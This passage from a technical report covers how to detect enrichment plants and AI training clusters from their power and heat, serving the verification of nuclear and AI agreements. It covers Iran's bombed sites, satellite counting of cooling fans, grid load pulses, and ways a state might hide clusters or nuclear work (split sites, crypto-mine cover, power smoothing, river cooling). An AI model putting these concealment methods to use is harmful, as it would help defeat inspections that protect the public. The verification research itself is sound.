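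Grossi told the IAEA's board on 16 June that the agency had no indication of a physical attack on the underground hall, but that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges there. In a BBC interview the same day, he said they had very probably been severely damaged or destroyed. Albright's institute had drawn a similar conclusion from the wrecked electrical equipment.

The inference depends on how fast the machines stopped. In 2021 Albright described the emergency supply as deep inside the plant, but the generators Israel destroyed in 2025 were on the surface. If batteries underground kept the frequency converters working long enough, operators could have slowed some machines safely. The inference also applies only to machines that were spinning. Iran Watch estimates that Iran was running about 10,700 of its 14,600 advanced centrifuges across its declared plants at the end of May.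 The remaining 3,900 or so would have been much less vulnerable to a power cut, and some may be salvageable.

Nobody has been able to test the inference, because bombs soon hit the plant and could also have caused the damage. Images from 14 June showed two or three small craters above the underground halls. Albright and Faragasso revised their estimate of the damage upwards, and Grossi later said that Israel appeared to have used ground-penetrating munitions against the main hall. On 22 June the United States dropped at least one much larger bunker-buster on the same plant. Inspectors might eventually find thousands of broken rotors and be unable to tell which of these events broke them.

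At Fordow, American bombers aimed at the plant's links to the surface. They dropped twelve bunker-busters, and images taken afterwards show six holes in two groups of three. Albright and Faragasso matched the two groups to the ventilation shaft and to a service structure above one end of the centrifuge hall. Iran covered that structure with earth soon after installing it in late 2009, but a satellite had already photographed it.

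### The heat signal near Fordow

That night two satellites recorded intense heat about 3 km north of Fordow, at 2:27 and 2:53 a.m. Iranian time (22:57 and 23:23 Universal Time). Both carry VIIRS, an American instrument that can detect fires in darkness. The Payne Institute's *Infrared Anomaly Near Fordow* (2025), a commentary by researchers at the Colorado School of Mines, estimates a temperature of 1,200 kelvin (about 930 °C) and a radiant output of 2 MW.

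The temperature of the 2 MW signal rules out waste heat from centrifuges, which leaves through coolers at a few tens of degrees. The figure could easily mislead because it exceeds the 1.2 MW upper estimate for Fordow's planned load. A surface at 1,200 kelvin radiates about 118 kW per square metre, so 17 square metres of flame, roughly the area of a burning lorry, could have produced the whole signal. The method behind the estimate detects flares, fires and explosions (Zhizhin, Elvidge and Bazilian, 2025, *Rapid Conflict Monitoring of Israeli Strikes on Iran in June, 2025*).

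The Payne Institute thought the most likely source was an air-defence site on fire after an attack. Al Jazeera's fact-checkers had identified a damaged air-defence site in satellite images. But missile launches were also possible, and the two passes do not show when the fire started.

Even the order of events is uncertain. The commentary places the heat before the bombing, but the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said the first bombs hit Fordow at 2:10 a.m. Iranian time, which was 17 minutes before the first satellite passed. A log in Defense Mirror's *Massive Blast in Iran's Fordow Nuclear Site After US Strike* puts an explosion at Fordow at 2:38, between the two passes if the log uses Iranian time. Iran International's *NASA fire system detects significant heat-generating event near Fordow* (2025) reports that NASA's fire-monitoring system also detected heat near Fordow, about half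 an hour before President Trump announced the strikes. That system also uses VIIRS data, so the detection was probably of the same fire and not independent confirmation.

### Iran's plants in late 2026

Seventeen months after the first strikes, IAEA inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the agency then stopped verification in Iran, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026). Inspections had only partly resumed by the autumn. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi told the board in November that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power station in the previous quarter. Four Western governments, citing Grossi, said there was no technical obstacle to visiting the other sites. Iran had told the agency in February that normal safeguards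 were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA (2026).

Iranian officials say that enrichment has stopped because of the damage. It is unclear whether Natanz or Fordow has a working power supply again. Satellite images showed activity at both sites early in 2026, but the IAEA could not determine its purpose without access, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. A repaired substation would not prove that enrichment had resumed, since workers clearing a damaged tunnel also need power for lighting, pumps and ventilation.

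The IAEA knows even less about a fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing, and inspectors were due to visit the next morning. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also places the plant in those tunnels. According to Iran International, the institute judged in September 2025 that the plant was not ready to operate, partly because American strikes had wrecked the entrances and ventilation.

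### What a missing power supply proves

A centrifuge plant cannot enrich uranium without electricity. This is a strong argument against large-scale operation at Natanz, because 18,400 machines and their support systems would need up to about 7 MW. Diesel generators could supply that, but they would burn more than 40,000 litres a day, and the fuel tankers would be easy to spot.

The argument is much weaker for part of a plant. One cascade of 174 machines needs perhaps 70 kW, which a generator on a trailer or a buried low-voltage cable could provide. An analyst who sees a wrecked substation can therefore rule out full production, but not a single working cascade. The analyst also cannot tell from the lack of power what has happened to the uranium. Before the strikes Iran had more than 400 kg enriched to 60 per cent, and inspectors have not been able to account for it since.

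That stock makes small secret plants more important. Iran Watch has estimated how long plants of three sizes would take to make weapon-grade uranium for five bombs, at 20 kg per bomb. The table adds each plant's floor area, at one square metre per machine, and its electrical load. The lower load assumes 100 kWh per SWU and the higher one 400 watts per machine, including support systems. The last row applies the same method to a single cascade of IR-6s, Iran's most productive model in large-scale use.

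| Centrifuges | Floor area | Electrical load | Time from 60 per cent uranium | Time from 5 per cent uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,132 | 3,100 m² | 160 kW–1.3 MW | 15 days | 5 months |
| 1,566 | 1,600 m² | 80–630 kW | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,044 | 1,000 m² | 50–420 kW | 45 days | 16 months |
| 174 (IR-6 only) | 170 m² | 13–70 kW | 6 months | 5 years |

Starting from 60 per cent, fuel for five bombs takes about 560 SWU, roughly a tenth of the work in the earlier example of one bomb from natural uranium. The single cascade would fit in a large house. These times are minimums for machines that already work, and they leave out the months needed to build the plant and install the cascades. Iran would also have to recover the uranium and have enough centrifuges. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran secretly made 10 per cent more centrifuges than it installed between 2021 and 2025, it has about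 1,300 spare advanced machines.

Satellite analysts looking for substations or warm roofs would have little chance of finding any of the plants in the table. Damage to the known plants doesn't make secret ones easier to find, and it gives Iran a reason to work at undeclared sites. Iran Watch assumes that the risk of discovery through an informant or a lapse in security grows with every day a secret plant operates. It argues that the June 2025 strikes showed Israeli intelligence had thoroughly penetrated the nuclear programme, which would make even a small plant risky to staff.

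## 2023–2026: how visible an AI training cluster is

An AI training cluster is a large set of specialised chips, usually in one data centre, that work together to train a model. The largest AI data centres now have about as much power as the Soviet diffusion plant whose supply Charles Reeves estimated from a magazine photograph. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research institute Epoch AI, the biggest site in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. It had about 1,037 MW of computing equipment. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 followed with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

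These figures leave out cooling and other support systems. To include them, Epoch AI multiplies by 1.2 for large operators such as Amazon, which brings New Carlisle to about 1,240 MW. Almost all of that power becomes heat, roughly 40 times as much as a reactor making one bomb's worth of plutonium a year gives off. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

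Companies build these sites openly, announcing them and applying for permits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the Abilene site needs a few thousand construction workers. The open questions are how accurately outsiders can measure such a site, and how small or well disguised a cluster would have to be for them to miss it.

### Estimating megawatts from fans

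According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts usually start with a news report, company statement or permit that names a town or county, then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county for freshly cleared land and found large buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana.

Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, stands around the building or on its roof. A row of backup diesel generators stands alongside. A substation is nearby, since even a site that starts on its own generators almost always joins the grid later.

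The analysts then identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans, which takes images with detail of about 30 cm. From the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The site's computing power follows from

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

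where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At one building on Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which by the industry's usual conversion corresponds to 212 MW.

Analysts can check the estimate in two other ways. If they know the number and type of chips, they multiply the number by the server power per chip, then add 14 per cent for other computing equipment. Air-quality permits list the site's diesel generators and their capacity, which is enough for the full load at many data centres but often not at the largest. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

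Going by the product specifications, the cooling estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but they fell between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference figures Epoch AI could find. Epoch AI had partly tuned its method on those figures, so the close match is weaker evidence than it seems. It judges that an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. For New Carlisle, that means between 740 and 1,450 MW, so any of the three sites with the highest estimates could be the largest.

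The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI first estimated that part of Fairwater used 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers. Amazon's standard halls have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. If each chip and its supporting equipment use about a kilowatt, such a hall uses tens of megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images.

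Satellite images of cooling equipment can help test an owner's claims about a cluster's capacity. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, satellite images suggested that it had only 350 MW of cooling. Ten months later, Epoch AI still put the site slightly below a gigawatt.

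### Steady by the hour, unsteady by the second

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments might enforce an AI agreement, suggests searching utility records for loads that are high, continuous and nearly the same by day and night. A gaseous diffusion plant has the same pattern. A training cluster's load is steady over hours and days but varies from second to second.

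*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains why a training cluster's power use repeatedly rises and falls. Training proceeds in short rounds. In each round, every chip (usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU) uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model should change. The chips must then combine their results before any of them can start the next round. They draw close to their maximum rated power while they calculate, but their power can fall almost to its idle level while they exchange results.

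The chips in a training cluster change their power draw together, so the changes add up, whereas those of a city's households largely cancel out because people switch appliances on and off at different times. GPUs account for more than half the power of the servers that Choukse and colleagues examined. If they took half the power of a 100 MW cluster and fell to a fifth of their maximum during each data exchange, the site's power draw would swing by 40 MW. Choukse and colleagues write that the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. In their measurements from a large training job, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) adds that the same synchronised step reaches the site's substation and its connection to the grid.

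Interruptions cause larger changes in load. Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Large Loads*, a report by grid engineers, explain that one failed machine stops the entire job. The site can then lose 30 to 50 per cent of its active load almost at once, and this can happen tens of times a day.

Grid operators worry mainly about resonance. Turbine shafts and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of them can build up damaging vibrations. In January 2019 a faulty power station in Florida set off oscillations with a source of only about 200 MW. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) issued its highest level of alert about computing loads. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 MW of such load had disappeared within seconds in some events. Some of the largest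 drops were unrelated to training rounds. CIGRE USNC (2025), the American branch of an association of grid engineers, lists two occasions when several data centres on the Dominion utility's network tripped together, each time removing about 1,500 MW.

Choukse and colleagues tested three remedies:

- A program called Firefly watches each GPU and runs pointless calculations whenever its activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5 per cent, but wasted energy and tied up many of the servers' other processors.
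- NVIDIA's GB200 chips can enforce a minimum power level. In a simulation using the power record of a real training job, a floor at 90 per cent of the rated maximum raised energy use by 10.5 per cent. The chips could still swing by at least 20 per cent of their rated power, so a 100 MW job could not meet a utility's limit of 10 MW.
- Batteries in the racks can charge during the dips and discharge during the peaks. This wastes little energy, but batteries big enough to smooth the start and end of a whole job would be expensive.

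They recommend combining the chips' own controls with batteries.

The load varies much less when averaged over longer periods. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) describes training jobs that run continuously for days or weeks at high demand. Even so, demand is below the site's maximum for much of the time. Meier and colleagues put a training centre's baseline at around 60 to 70 per cent of its peak, so an analyst who assumed that a cluster always runs at full capacity would overestimate its energy use.

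During inference, when a finished model answers requests, power use jumps as each batch arrives and can drop by 80 to 90 per cent in under a second when the batch ends. Across a large site, the swings from many independent requests partly cancel out, and Meier and colleagues rate inference as less variable overall than training. Power use also depends on when people are awake. The Texas grid operator found that data centres classified as cloud computing follow the general daily rise and fall in demand, while those used for storage vary much less.

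How often a meter takes a reading affects whether it can detect a training cluster. If each training round lasts two seconds, a meter that records 15-minute averages covers 450 rounds per reading, and the cluster's load looks as flat as a diffusion plant's. An instrument that samples many times a second would show a regular pulse. An aluminium smelter has no such pulse, and an arc furnace's load flickers irregularly. With a fast recorder on the right line, power use can therefore help to identify a training cluster in a way it could not identify a centrifuge hall.

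NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), the text of the May alert, asks grid companies to install such recorders and to find out whether each site will do training, inference or cryptocurrency mining. These steps are not mandatory. The remedies for power swings would also remove the pulse, so an operator could use them to hide a training cluster, though this would take roughly a tenth more electricity.

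### How clusters get rid of heat

At the high end, cooling takes 30 to 40 per cent of a data centre's electricity, according to Meier and colleagues, though efficient sites use far less. Engineers usually measure a site's overall efficiency by its power usage effectiveness, the energy used by the whole facility divided by that used by its computing equipment. The industry average is about 1.56, and Google reports 1.09 for its own data centres. The choice of cooling system affects what an observer can see.

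| Cooling system | How it works | What an image shows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative towers | Warm water meets outside air and some of it evaporates | A few large fans, sometimes a plume | Google, Omaha |
| Air-cooled chillers | Refrigeration machines cool the water and fans blow the heat away | Long rows of boxes with many small fans | Stargate, Abilene |
| Dry coolers or air-cooled condensers | Fans blow air over coils, and no water evaporates | A wide field of fans without a plume | Microsoft, Fairwater |
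| Cooling largely within the building | Little equipment stands outside | Little that an analyst can count | Standard Amazon halls |

At Zhang and von Hippel's rate, the Omaha building's seven towers would evaporate up to 7,000 tonnes of water a day at full load. A dry system uses almost no water, so it could not be detected from water records, but it needs more equipment outdoors.

Thermal images have been useful mainly at close range. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal pictures from drones to tell whether a site has started running and what kind of equipment it has. From orbit, the signal is weaker than a site's power use would suggest. The 14 fans at Omaha have a combined opening of about 330 square metres. If the air leaving them were 14.5 °C warmer than the surroundings, as Zhang and von Hippel calculated for the towers at Tomsk-7, the signal would be just below Landsat 8's detection limit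 under the assumptions used earlier, even if all the towers were in one pixel. A visible plume would add to the signal. At Abilene or Fairwater, a satellite would hardly detect the dry exhaust and would mostly record warm metal. A sensor with 3.5 m pixels should be able to show individual large fans.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest another test. Chips run constantly, so a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day while other buildings warm and cool. This test would avoid part of the problem at Yongbyon, where daytime images probably recorded sunlight on dark roofs. However, it needs images from several times of day, and it would also pick out cold stores and factories that run around the clock.

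### How small a cluster could go unnoticed

Proposed international limits on AI development depend on finding undeclared clusters, and researchers have borrowed many ideas for finding them from nuclear inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposed watching for undeclared construction by satellite and monitoring purchases of data-centre equipment. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, considered infrared imaging particularly promising, and argued that energy monitoring could work because electricity use is directly related to computation. Scher and Thiergart (2025) thought satellites were unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres and might struggle to distinguish them from other industrial buildings. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*,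 expected satellite and aerial images to help most when inspectors could visit suspect sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A 10 MW data centre needs a bank of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers but occupies only about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A 1 MW data centre usually has an air-cooled chiller like those at hospitals and supermarkets. A 100 kW cluster fits into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

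The estimate rests on little evidence, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from a single image classifier written by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are too few to set a precise threshold, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The classifier was also tested on data centres whose owners had not tried to hide them. In a search of a whole country, false alarms could outnumber real finds, as they would for centrifuge halls.

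Whether a 10 MW limit is good enough depends on what an agreement prohibits. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban training runs above a set amount of computation, with thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations. The table shows how long clusters of each size would take to reach these thresholds. It uses Epoch AI's figure for an H100's peak speed, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assumes that training runs at a third of that speed.

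| Cluster, in H100s | Power | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 6 months | 5 years | 480 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 18 days | 6 months | 48 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2 days | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 4 hours | 2 days | 6 months |

If training runs above 10²⁷ operations were banned, inspectors would have to look for clusters drawing about 100 MW, on the scale of Iraq's plant at Tarmiya. If the limit were 10²⁴, a 1 MW cluster could exceed it in less than three weeks and would be about as hard to find as a centrifuge plant.

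Better chips need less power for the same computation. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. At the projected ratio, a 10 MW cluster would match about 23,000 H100s instead of 10,000. An agreement based on megawatts would therefore allow more computation every year, just as better barriers let the diffusion plants do more enrichment with the same power.

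Records of chip sales may be more useful than heat. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a very rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. By December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database of sites covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30 to 79 per cent). Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret but spread over sites below 100 MW, which are harder to find and which Epoch AI has largely left for later.

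### Private power, rivers and many small sites

These estimates change if the owner wants to hide the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten think an operator could then conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they expect the upper end to be difficult. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI is more confident that large sites will be found, because they need such big chillers. The two views are compatible for clusters of 1,000 MW and differ mainly for those of 10 to 100 MW, where concealment depends on how the operator powers and cools them.

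An operator can keep a cluster out of utility records by generating power on site. Koopmanschap and Barten call this relatively straightforward at any scale, but it creates other signs that can be detected. Diesel generators supplying 10 MW would burn about 60,000 litres a day, or two tanker loads. Gas turbines need a pipeline and give off more waste heat than the cluster itself. In the United States they also need an air-quality permit. According to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI used such permits, land-use maps and images of cooling equipment to estimate the power of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at 691 MW, although Meta had spread the site over tents, rented halls and older buildings.

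Power swings are another difficulty for a site cut off from the grid. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that they make it harder to rely on simple gas turbines alone and often require a mix of energy sources. NVIDIA says generating plants take between one and 90 minutes to respond, which is far too slow for a load that changes every second. The operator would need batteries or power smoothing on the chips.

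Cooling is easier to hide beside a river. A system like the one at Syria's al-Kibar reactor, designed for about 25 MWt, could cool a cluster of about 25,000 H100s without the fans and towers on which Epoch AI's method and the 10 MW estimate both depend. The reactor needed only a modest electricity supply, but the cluster would need the full 25 MW, so its power line would be its most visible feature. The sea could also cool a cluster. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states might evade an agreement by putting data centres under water, and describes the feasibility of training frontier models there as unclear. An underwater cluster of any size would still need a power cable and ships to install and service it.

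Putting a cluster underground hides the building, but the operator still has to remove the heat. Removing 10 MW with chilled water that warms by 5 °C takes nearly half a cubic metre of water a second, which a pipe a little over half a metre across can carry. If no river is nearby, the pipe has to lead to coolers on the surface. Scher and Thiergart suggest using geophysical sensors, which can detect underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, since somebody has to place them near the right site and an operator can damp the vibrations.

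Splitting one cluster across many sites is probably the best way to stay below the threshold. A hundred sites of 1 MW could hold 100,000 H100s without any site looking unusual. The sites would have to exchange results over long distances, which slows training, though methods that need less communication are improving. More sites would also need more staff, who might reveal the project.

Meier and colleagues describe how an analyst with grid data could detect a training job split across several data centres. When one site fails, the others pause too. Ten sites that repeatedly lost load at the same moment, without a grid fault, would be hard to explain as unrelated businesses. At 1 MW each, the drops would probably be lost in the grid's normal variation unless somebody compared the sites' own meters.

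US regulation has a similar gap. NERC is preparing to register computing loads of 20 MW or more that connect at 60 kilovolts or higher. An operator could stay below both limits by using sites of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider hard to find.

### Cryptocurrency mines as a precedent

An operator could also put a cluster inside an existing industry. Cryptocurrency mining would be the closest match, because a mine is a warehouse full of specialised chips that run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US Energy Information Administration count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The mines averaged 75 MW each, and the largest were up to 500 MW. A mine of average size could supply a cluster of tens of thousands of H100s without a new power line.

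An AI cluster disguised as a cryptocurrency mine might be given away by its response to electricity prices. Miners usually cut their load when electricity becomes expensive, but an operator in a hurry to finish a training run would not want to stop whenever the price rose. A supposed mine that kept running through every price peak would deserve a closer look, and so would one whose power use pulsed every second or two. Meier and colleagues note that mines have no backup power, but a disguised cluster could do without it too, because a training job can resume from its last saved state after a power cut. NERC wants grid companies to carry out new studies when a mine becomes an AI training site, but this depends on the owner reporting the change.

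Police and utilities have found small illegal cryptocurrency mines. In May 2021 police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit in Sandwell that they thought was a cannabis farm, because people had been visiting at all hours, the building had extra wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 computers mining bitcoin. The heat had helped lead them to the building, but they had mistaken its source. If each computer used 1.5 to 3 kW, as mining machines typically do, the unit drew 150 to 300 kW, about as much as a small centrifuge plant or a few hundred H100s.

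The network operator established that the Sandwell mine was stealing electricity. Theft leaves a gap between the power a utility sends down a line and the power its customers' meters record, which gives the utility a reason to investigate and a way to narrow the search. A cluster that paid its bills would leave no such gap, so to find it the utility would have to compare each customer's use with its stated business. Inspectors did this at Al Hamath in 1991, where more than a megawatt of electrical capacity did not fit an Iraqi officer's claim that the site was a truck depot.

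## Could an AI cluster hide a nuclear plant's power and heat?

Comparing a building's power use with its stated business works less well for an AI data centre, which can account for almost any amount of electricity and cooling, as well as guards. An undeclared nuclear plant on the same site might still be detectable, depending on how much power it uses and whether its energy comes in through the electricity meter.

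### Open pairings and the missing warning

No proposal or warning published in 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a data centre as cover for secret nuclear work. The literature on AI agreements is concerned with hidden chips, and the closest it comes is the reverse case, in which a state might power a hidden cluster from a secret reactor. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI training with uranium enrichment because both depend on an input that is hard to make. It shows Amazon's 960 MW campus beside a nuclear power station and calls both halves of the picture "detectable and monitorable".

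Several projects openly put the two industries side by side. On 29 July 2026 the American government announced a 1.8 GW AI campus on the site of the old gaseous diffusion plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) lists the site's existing transmission lines and water supply among its attractions, which the diffusion plant also needed. By February, crews had begun clearing trees there for a uranium enrichment plant that the start-up General Matter plans on about 100 acres, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). A second company wants to enrich uranium with lasers nearby. *Hyperscale data center, natural gas-fired project planned for Paducah's former nuclear plant* (Niemeyer, 2026) reports local opposition from a residents' group worried about building on contaminated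 land. Nobody quoted there raises proliferation, which is unsurprising because the United States already has nuclear weapons.

The government has similar plans for Savannah River, a former plutonium site in South Carolina, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites*. BISI's *Pits for AI* describes another open scheme, which would turn plutonium from warheads into fuel for reactors that power data centres. BISI sees a proliferation risk in making and reprocessing this fuel, but the plutonium would be in a declared programme.

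### Four plants on one electricity bill

The table gives each plant's load as a percentage of a 300 MW cluster's load and of a 1,000 MW cluster's, with cooling included in both. The centrifuge and diffusion plants make one bomb's worth of uranium a year. The calutron row uses the range estimated earlier for Tarmiya at full size.

| Plant | Load | Against 300 MW | Against 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
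| Centrifuges | 30–180 kW of electricity | 0.01–0.06% | 0.003–0.02% |
| Gaseous diffusion | 1.5 MW of electricity | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Calutrons, Tarmiya-sized | 10–175 MW of electricity | 3–58% | 1–18% |
| Reactor | 25–30 MW of heat | 8–10% | 2.5–3% |

Utilities bill large customers from revenue meters. The two stricter international accuracy classes for these meters allow errors of 0.2 and 0.5 per cent under ideal conditions, and more when current and voltage are out of step, according to powerquality.blog's *Revenue Accurate vs. Revenue Certified/Grade* (2026). At a 300 MW site these errors are 0.6 and 1.5 MW, and at a 1,000 MW site they are 2 and 5 MW. The centrifuge plant's power draw is far below all four figures. The diffusion plant's draw is larger than the 0.2 per cent meter's error at the 300 MW site but smaller than its error at the 1,000 MW site.

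Even a load larger than the meter's error can go unnoticed, because the meter records only the site's total consumption. To detect it, an inspector also needs to know how much the site would have used without the plant. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a data centre's consumption with the level its operator reports to catch unauthorised training. The same comparison could reveal a nuclear plant if the reported level is accurate and the data centre's own load is predictable.

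The power draw of AI clusters is not very predictable. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026) reports that Southern Company, an American utility, limits how much a facility's power draw may swing at its grid connection. The limit is 10 MW at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 cycles a second and 2.5 MW from 5 to 55, and it applies separately to each band 0.1 cycles a second wide. The utility therefore allows swings more than six times as large as the diffusion plant's entire load. But swings that fast average out in a 15-minute reading, so they would hide a steady load only from somebody watching second by second.

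Slower changes in load make the comparison less certain than fast ones do. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) treats a cluster's load as the result of two processes, the pulsing within each training job and the scheduling of jobs on the site. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that changes in users' demand make the load hard to forecast over minutes to hours, and that the big cloud companies rarely disclose their loads because they consider them commercially sensitive. Meier and colleagues estimate that a training centre's baseline is 60 to 70 per cent of its peak. For a site with a 300 MW peak, the baseline would be between 180 and 210 MW, and that 30 MW range is 20 times the diffusion plant's load.

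A centrifuge plant would not show up at the site's main meter. At Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1.3 kW per chip, it would use as much power as 20 to 140 H100s, and a 300 MW cluster holds roughly 200,000. Operators of a cluster that size would hardly notice if that many chips failed.

A power meter on each building could help reveal a centrifuge hall declared as a data hall, because the hall would use too little power. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (Physics Today, 2008) put a typical centrifuge plant's consumption at about 160 watts per square metre, about the same as a restaurant or canteen. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW data centre on 2,000 square metres uses about 5,000 watts per square metre. The centrifuge hall would therefore draw only about a thirtieth of the expected power, which would be a good reason to inspect it. Metering would not help if the hall were declared as a store or an office,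 and a large campus has plenty of those.

**Gaseous diffusion.** Detecting a diffusion plant would depend on who controls the meters. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a possible regime under an AI agreement in which inspectors measure the power going to the chips themselves. If inspectors also metered the cooling equipment, they could subtract both loads from the site's total. With an error of 0.2 per cent in both the total and the combined loads, the difference would be uncertain by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.85 MW at the 300 MW site and 2.8 MW at the 1,000 MW site. The diffusion plant would stand out at the smaller site but not at the larger one.

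The plant's heat might be easier to spot. By Bernstein's calculation, a diffusion hall's roof would be about 9 °C warmer on a cold day than the roof of a hall kept at 25 °C, as a data centre might be. At the power density of Lanzhou or Portsmouth, the plant would cover about 600 square metres, or about 50 pixels in an image from a thermal satellite with 3.5 m resolution. It would probably be larger, because making weapon-grade uranium takes more than 3,500 stages, however small each one is. Sunshine and roofing material could still mislead an analyst, but the roof could be fairly compared with that of a neighbouring data hall in the same image.

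A calutron plant at the upper end of Tarmiya's range would be hard to explain at either site. Large operators typically use about 1.2 MW in total for every megawatt of computing, so a 300 MW site has some 250 MW of computing equipment. Another 175 MW for the calutrons would raise the ratio to 1.9, which is worse than the industry average of 1.56 and far too high for a new site. At a 1,000 MW site, the ratio would rise to 1.41. An ageing data centre might be that inefficient, but a company paying for a gigawatt would not accept it.

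An extra 10 MW, at the low end of the range, would raise the ratio from 1.20 to 1.24 at the smaller site and to 1.21 at the larger, and a warm summer could do the same. The inspector would then have to rely on the equipment itself. Iraq's magnets needed thousands of tonnes of iron, and a hall full of them would be easy to tell from a hall of servers.

### Heat that nobody paid for

A site's heat output matches its electricity use whether it runs computers, centrifuges or both, so comparing the two can't reveal enrichment. A plutonium-production reactor would give off more heat than the electricity it uses, because its heat comes from fission. It would need electricity only for its pumps and blowers, so it would be almost as inconspicuous as centrifuges in the site's electricity use, but its cooling system would have to remove another 25 to 30 MW of heat.

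An inspector can measure that heat wherever it leaves in water:

H = 4.2 × F × ΔT

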